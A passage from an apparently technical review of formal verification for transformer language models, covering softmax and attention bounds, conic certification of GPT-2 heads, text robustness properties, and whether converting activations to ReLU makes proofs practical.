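| 1 layer, SST | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.8 |
| 3 layers, SST | 1.05 | 1.76 | 102 |
| 6 layers, SST | 11.4 | 12.6 | 974 |
| 6 layers, Yelp | 8.1 | 9.4 | 673 |
| TinyBERT, SST | 4.3 | 5.3 | 281 |
| TinyBERT, Yelp | 2.3 | 3.3 | 175 |

The gradient search made little difference with one layer. At best, it proved values of ε 3.6 times as large as the baseline's with six layers, and about 2.7 times as large on TinyBERT. Going from three layers to six made the search almost ten times slower, and OPT-6.7B has 32 layers.

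BuFFeT is incomplete, so its failure to prove a larger ε does not show that the model is fragile. Its proofs cover only changes to a single word. The eight standard transformers also use an easier form of normalization, which leaves out the division by the standard deviation.

TinyBERT imitates BERT, which uses GELU, so the ReLU version of TinyBERT may be a converted network. But the experiment includes no GELU version, so it does not show whether ReLU made the proofs easier.

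### An exact bound for softmax

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi removed a different source of error. A verifier usually has an interval for each attention score and must minimize an average of some values c₁ to c_K, weighted by a softmax over the scores. Existing verifiers introduce error by enclosing the softmax in simpler functions, whereas their method, Vertex-Softmax, finds the minimum exactly.

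The weighted average is always smallest with every score at one end of its interval, which leaves 2ᴷ combinations for K tokens. After sorting the values, the verifier needs to check only K + 1 of them, because the best choice gives the highest scores to the smallest values and the lowest scores to the rest. For example, suppose the values are 0, 1 and 4 and each exponentiated score lies between 1 and 2. Raising none, one, two or all three of the scores from 1 to 2, starting with the smallest value's, gives averages of 1.67, 1.25, 1.2 and 1.67, so the minimum is 1.2.

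The method was tested on small image classifiers that treat patches of an image as tokens. In the first three rows of the table, the percentages are of correctly classified images. The last two rows cover networks that add a feed-forward part to the attention. In those rows, the percentages are of all images tested, and the verifier uses the better of the old and new bounds for each rival label.

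| Classifier | Radius | Proved with CROWN | Proved with the exact softmax bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 0 and 1, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| MNIST, ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| MNIST, ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), larger model | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| CIFAR-10 in grayscale | 0.01 | 0.4% | 2.6% |

The improvement is large in relative terms, but on ten digits at radius 0.03 almost 99% of the images still have no proof, so softmax was only one of the obstacles. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that no method can do better using only the intervals of the scores and the values. Further progress has to use the fact that the scores depend on the same inputs and cannot all reach the worst ends of their intervals at once.

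Branch-and-bound can use that information, because each split narrows everything that depends on the same input. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi ran α,β-CROWN's branch-and-bound on artificial attention blocks of only four tokens, limiting each trial to 600 seconds. In one setting it took 268 seconds on average and proved 12 of 24 cases. In another, with longer token vectors and a smaller radius, it took 395 seconds on average and proved 7 of 24. On the same cases, the exact softmax bound proved 15 in the first setting and 12 in the second, taking about 0.04 seconds each.

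Those numbers are better evidence about OPT than the absence of published attempts. The blocks have one layer and four tokens, and a ten-minute search often failed to settle the question. All the classifiers in these experiments also have a single attention layer, without layer normalization, so the results do not show how the bounds behave across several layers.

### Conic certification of single heads

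Ataei found that attention is hard to verify because it multiplies a varying query by a varying key. If two tokens vary within boxes and one of them supplies the query, finding the worst output of a single attention head is NP-hard. When the scores can move by a constant amount, no efficient algorithm can always find that output to within 1/200 of its range, unless P = NP. Conversion to ReLU doesn't change the query or key, so this difficulty is the same after conversion.

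The problem becomes easy if the query is fixed. Let sⱼ be the score of token j and hⱼ the value that the head reads from it, measured along one chosen direction. The head's output is

Σ exp(sⱼ)hⱼ / Σ exp(sⱼ),

and it exceeds a number λ exactly when Σ exp(sⱼ)(hⱼ − λ) is positive. With a fixed query, each term of this sum depends on one token only. A program can therefore maximize every term separately and adjust λ until the total is zero. On GPT-2 small this took a median of 0.13 seconds per case and gave the exact worst output.

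Lists of possible words are easy to handle too, even when the query varies. With 20 words and 10 candidates for each, there are 10²⁰ possible sentences, but for each of the 10 possible queries, the program only has to consider the 190 candidates for the other words, or 1,900 combinations of query and key in all. This works directly in the first layer, where each vector depends on one word. In later layers, each vector mixes information from several words, so the candidates are no longer independent.

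For the hard case, Ataei uses conic programming, a generalization of linear programming that can represent the exponential function and track products between variables. His relaxation handles an attention head's weights and values jointly. Halving the radius cuts the relaxation's error to about a quarter.

The method was tested on all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. When the vectors could move by 0.1% of their length, every bound was within 10% of the head's range of movement, and just over half were within 1%. When they could move by 1%, only 37% of the bounds were within 10%. The method was more accurate than CROWN in every case compared, but much slower. With a varying query, the median time rose from 22 seconds for 5 tokens to 382 seconds for 13. At the 13-token speed, bounding one output direction for each of the 144 heads takes about 15 hours.

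Each of these results concerns one head and small changes to its input vectors. They do not show which word GPT-2 will produce, because the output also depends on the other heads, the feed-forward layers and everything that follows. Ataei leaves certification through several layers to future work.

### What a proof about text would mean

Even a perfect verifier needs a property to prove, and properties of language are harder to state than changes to pixel values.

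A ball around a word's embedding is the easiest region to write down. It contains every vector within a distance ε of the embedding, and a proof shows that the output stays the same for all of them. But the model only receives embeddings of actual words. If the nearest other word is 0.9 away and the proof covers ε = 0.1, the ball contains no other word, so the proof doesn't apply to any rewording of the sentence. In the BuFFeT paper, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such balls may contain few meaningful words.

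Before starting a verifier, an engineer can compute the distance from the chosen word's embedding to every entry in the vocabulary and count those within ε. OPT's vocabulary has about 50,000 entries, so this is quick. ε-balls make more sense for continuous inputs, such as audio.

Properties defined with synonyms are closer to what users care about. For example, a property might require a review to keep its "positive" label when any of its words are replaced with listed synonyms. A proof covers exactly the sentences that the list allows, so its value depends on the list. If the list includes "cheap" as a synonym for "affordable", the replacement may make the review less positive, and a change of label may be correct.

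A sentence with few possible versions needs no verifier, because running the model on every version gives an exact answer. One replaceable word with ten choices gives ten versions. Five such words give 100,000 versions, which take about 17 minutes to run at 100 sentences per second. Ten words give 10 billion, which take about three years. This method works on the original smooth model, so there is no reason to convert a model for the small cases.

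For larger sets, the verifier can enclose the vectors for all of a word's synonyms in a box. A proof over the box covers every combination of synonyms. But the box also contains vectors that don't belong to any word, and a counterexample at one of those doesn't correspond to any sentence. The engineer must then search the real words near it, or split the box and try again.

Properties of generated text are harder still. To prove that a model never gives dangerous advice, someone must first define dangerous advice mathematically, for example with a second model that scores each reply. The proof would then cover both models, and its meaning would depend on whether the second model scores replies correctly.

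A narrower property, that the model's reply stays the same over the whole input region, is easier to define. Suppose the model always chooses the highest-scoring next token and its reply to the original prompt has 20 tokens. The verifier can try to prove that the first token keeps the highest score over the whole region. If it succeeds, it can treat that token as fixed and try to prove the same for the second, and so on. Twenty such proofs establish the property. In OPT-6.7B, each new position adds 524,288 ReLUs because its computation depends on earlier positions that still vary. The proofs would not show that the reply is true or harmless, and they would not apply if the model picked tokens at random.

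Most existing guarantees for large language models don't involve analyzing the network's calculations. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi list several. Erase-and-Check certifies a safety filter placed around a model against adversarial additions of limited length. Statistical methods bound how often a failure occurs over a distribution of prompts. Runtime monitors such as AgentSpec enforce stated rules. None of these methods proves what the network does on every input in a region, but they apply whether it uses GELU or ReLU.

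### Small classifiers on fixed embeddings

Complete verification becomes practical when the network being verified is a small part of a language system. In the safeNLP benchmark, a separate language model first turns a sentence into an embedding, and a small ReLU network with 30 inputs and 128 hidden units then classifies the embedding. The verifier has 20 seconds per problem. Such a classifier might recognize when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine.

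safeNLP is a standard problem for the tools in VNN-COMP. According to the 2025 report, CORA and nnenum entered it, and α,β-CROWN and PyRAT entered every benchmark. In a network with a single hidden layer, the formula for first-layer neurons gives the exact number of unstable neurons, so an engineer can calculate the maximum size of the search before starting it. One token in OPT-6.7B passes through 4,096 times as many ReLUs as an input to the safeNLP network.

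The proof covers the classifier but not the model that produces the embeddings. It shows that the classifier gives one label throughout a region of embeddings, but not that every rewording of a sentence lands in that region. Suppose an engineer runs the embedding model on 1,000 rewordings and finds that 950 fall inside. The engineer could check those 950 by running the classifier on them, but the proof also covers any other sentence whose embedding lies in the region. It does not cover the 50 that fell outside, and an attacker would look for more like them.

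Conversion has little benefit here. A network with 128 hidden units trains quickly, so an engineer can train it with ReLU from the start. The embedding model can keep its smooth activation because the verifier doesn't analyze it.

### A single feed-forward layer

A second realistic target is one feed-forward layer inside a larger model, provided that it has no gate. The layer computes

y = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

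which is piecewise linear. A property might be that the layer never adds more than a stated amount to the output in a chosen direction, for any x in a stated region. The direction could be one that raises the score of a particular next word.

One layer of OPT-6.7B has 4,096 inputs and 16,384 ReLUs. If each input can vary by ±0.001 and the weights in W₁ have an average absolute value of 0.02, each pre-activation can vary by about ±0.08 (4,096 × 0.02 × 0.001). If the pre-activations also follow the normal distribution from the earlier example, with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1, about 5.8% of the ReLUs, or roughly 950, are unstable.

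Splitting on all 950 is impossible, but it may not be necessary. The average error of the triangle relaxation is about a third of the half-width, or 0.027 per unstable neuron. If the output weights also have an average size of 0.02 and half of them have the harmful sign, the errors add up to

475 × 0.02 × 0.027 ≈ 0.26.

Without splitting, the verifier can prove any limit more than 0.26 above the true maximum. For tighter limits, it can split on the neurons with the largest errors. All the sizes in this example are assumptions, but an engineer can read the real ones from the model in a few minutes.

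The proof covers the layer only within the stated region. OPT-6.7B normalizes each vector before the feed-forward layer, so x is the normalized vector, and the proof doesn't show which prompts produce an x inside the region. The engineer can record x on many prompts and choose a region that contains most of the recorded vectors. Proving that all prompts of some kind produce an x inside the region would require bounds on attention and all the earlier layers, which raises the original difficulty again.

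The proof also does not cover what later layers do with y, and they may amplify a small change or cancel a large one. A limit on a single layer is therefore most useful when there is already a reason to care about that layer, such as experiments showing that it controls a particular behaviour.

### Whether conversion changes the answer

The best argument for converting a language model comes from two measurements on transformers. In the GenBaB experiments on small vision transformers, nearly all the additional proofs came from splitting ReLUs. Ataei examined why CROWN's bounds are loose on whole blocks of GPT-2, whose feed-forward layers use GELU. He predicted the error in the second-order part of a block's effect from its individual operations, and the prediction was typically about 140 times the true size of that part. Between 79% and 92% of the predicted error came from the activation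 function and the products of attention weights with values. A stable ReLU would add nothing to this error because it is linear.

However, that figure combines the effects of GELU and the attention products. The calculation also broke GELU into several simpler operations and counted an error for each. A verifier that encloses GELU as a single curve would probably add less error, without any conversion.

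The case against conversion is stronger for a whole model, because conversion does not make a complete proof practical for a model the size of OPT. OPT has used ReLU from the start, and complete proofs still seem out of reach. Its attention layers still multiply queries by keys, which is hard to verify. In many cases, a ten-minute search ran out of time with only four tokens, and 128 tokens would produce hundreds of thousands of unstable neurons even under a generous assumption. Stability penalties could lower that number, but researchers have tested them mainly on image classifiers with a few layers. Conversion would also reduce accuracy somewhat.

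Conversion is more useful for a proof about a single ungated feed-forward layer, because it makes the layer piecewise linear. An engineer could convert only that layer and fine-tune the model around it. This should reduce accuracy less than converting all the feed-forward layers, though it would need testing on the specific model.
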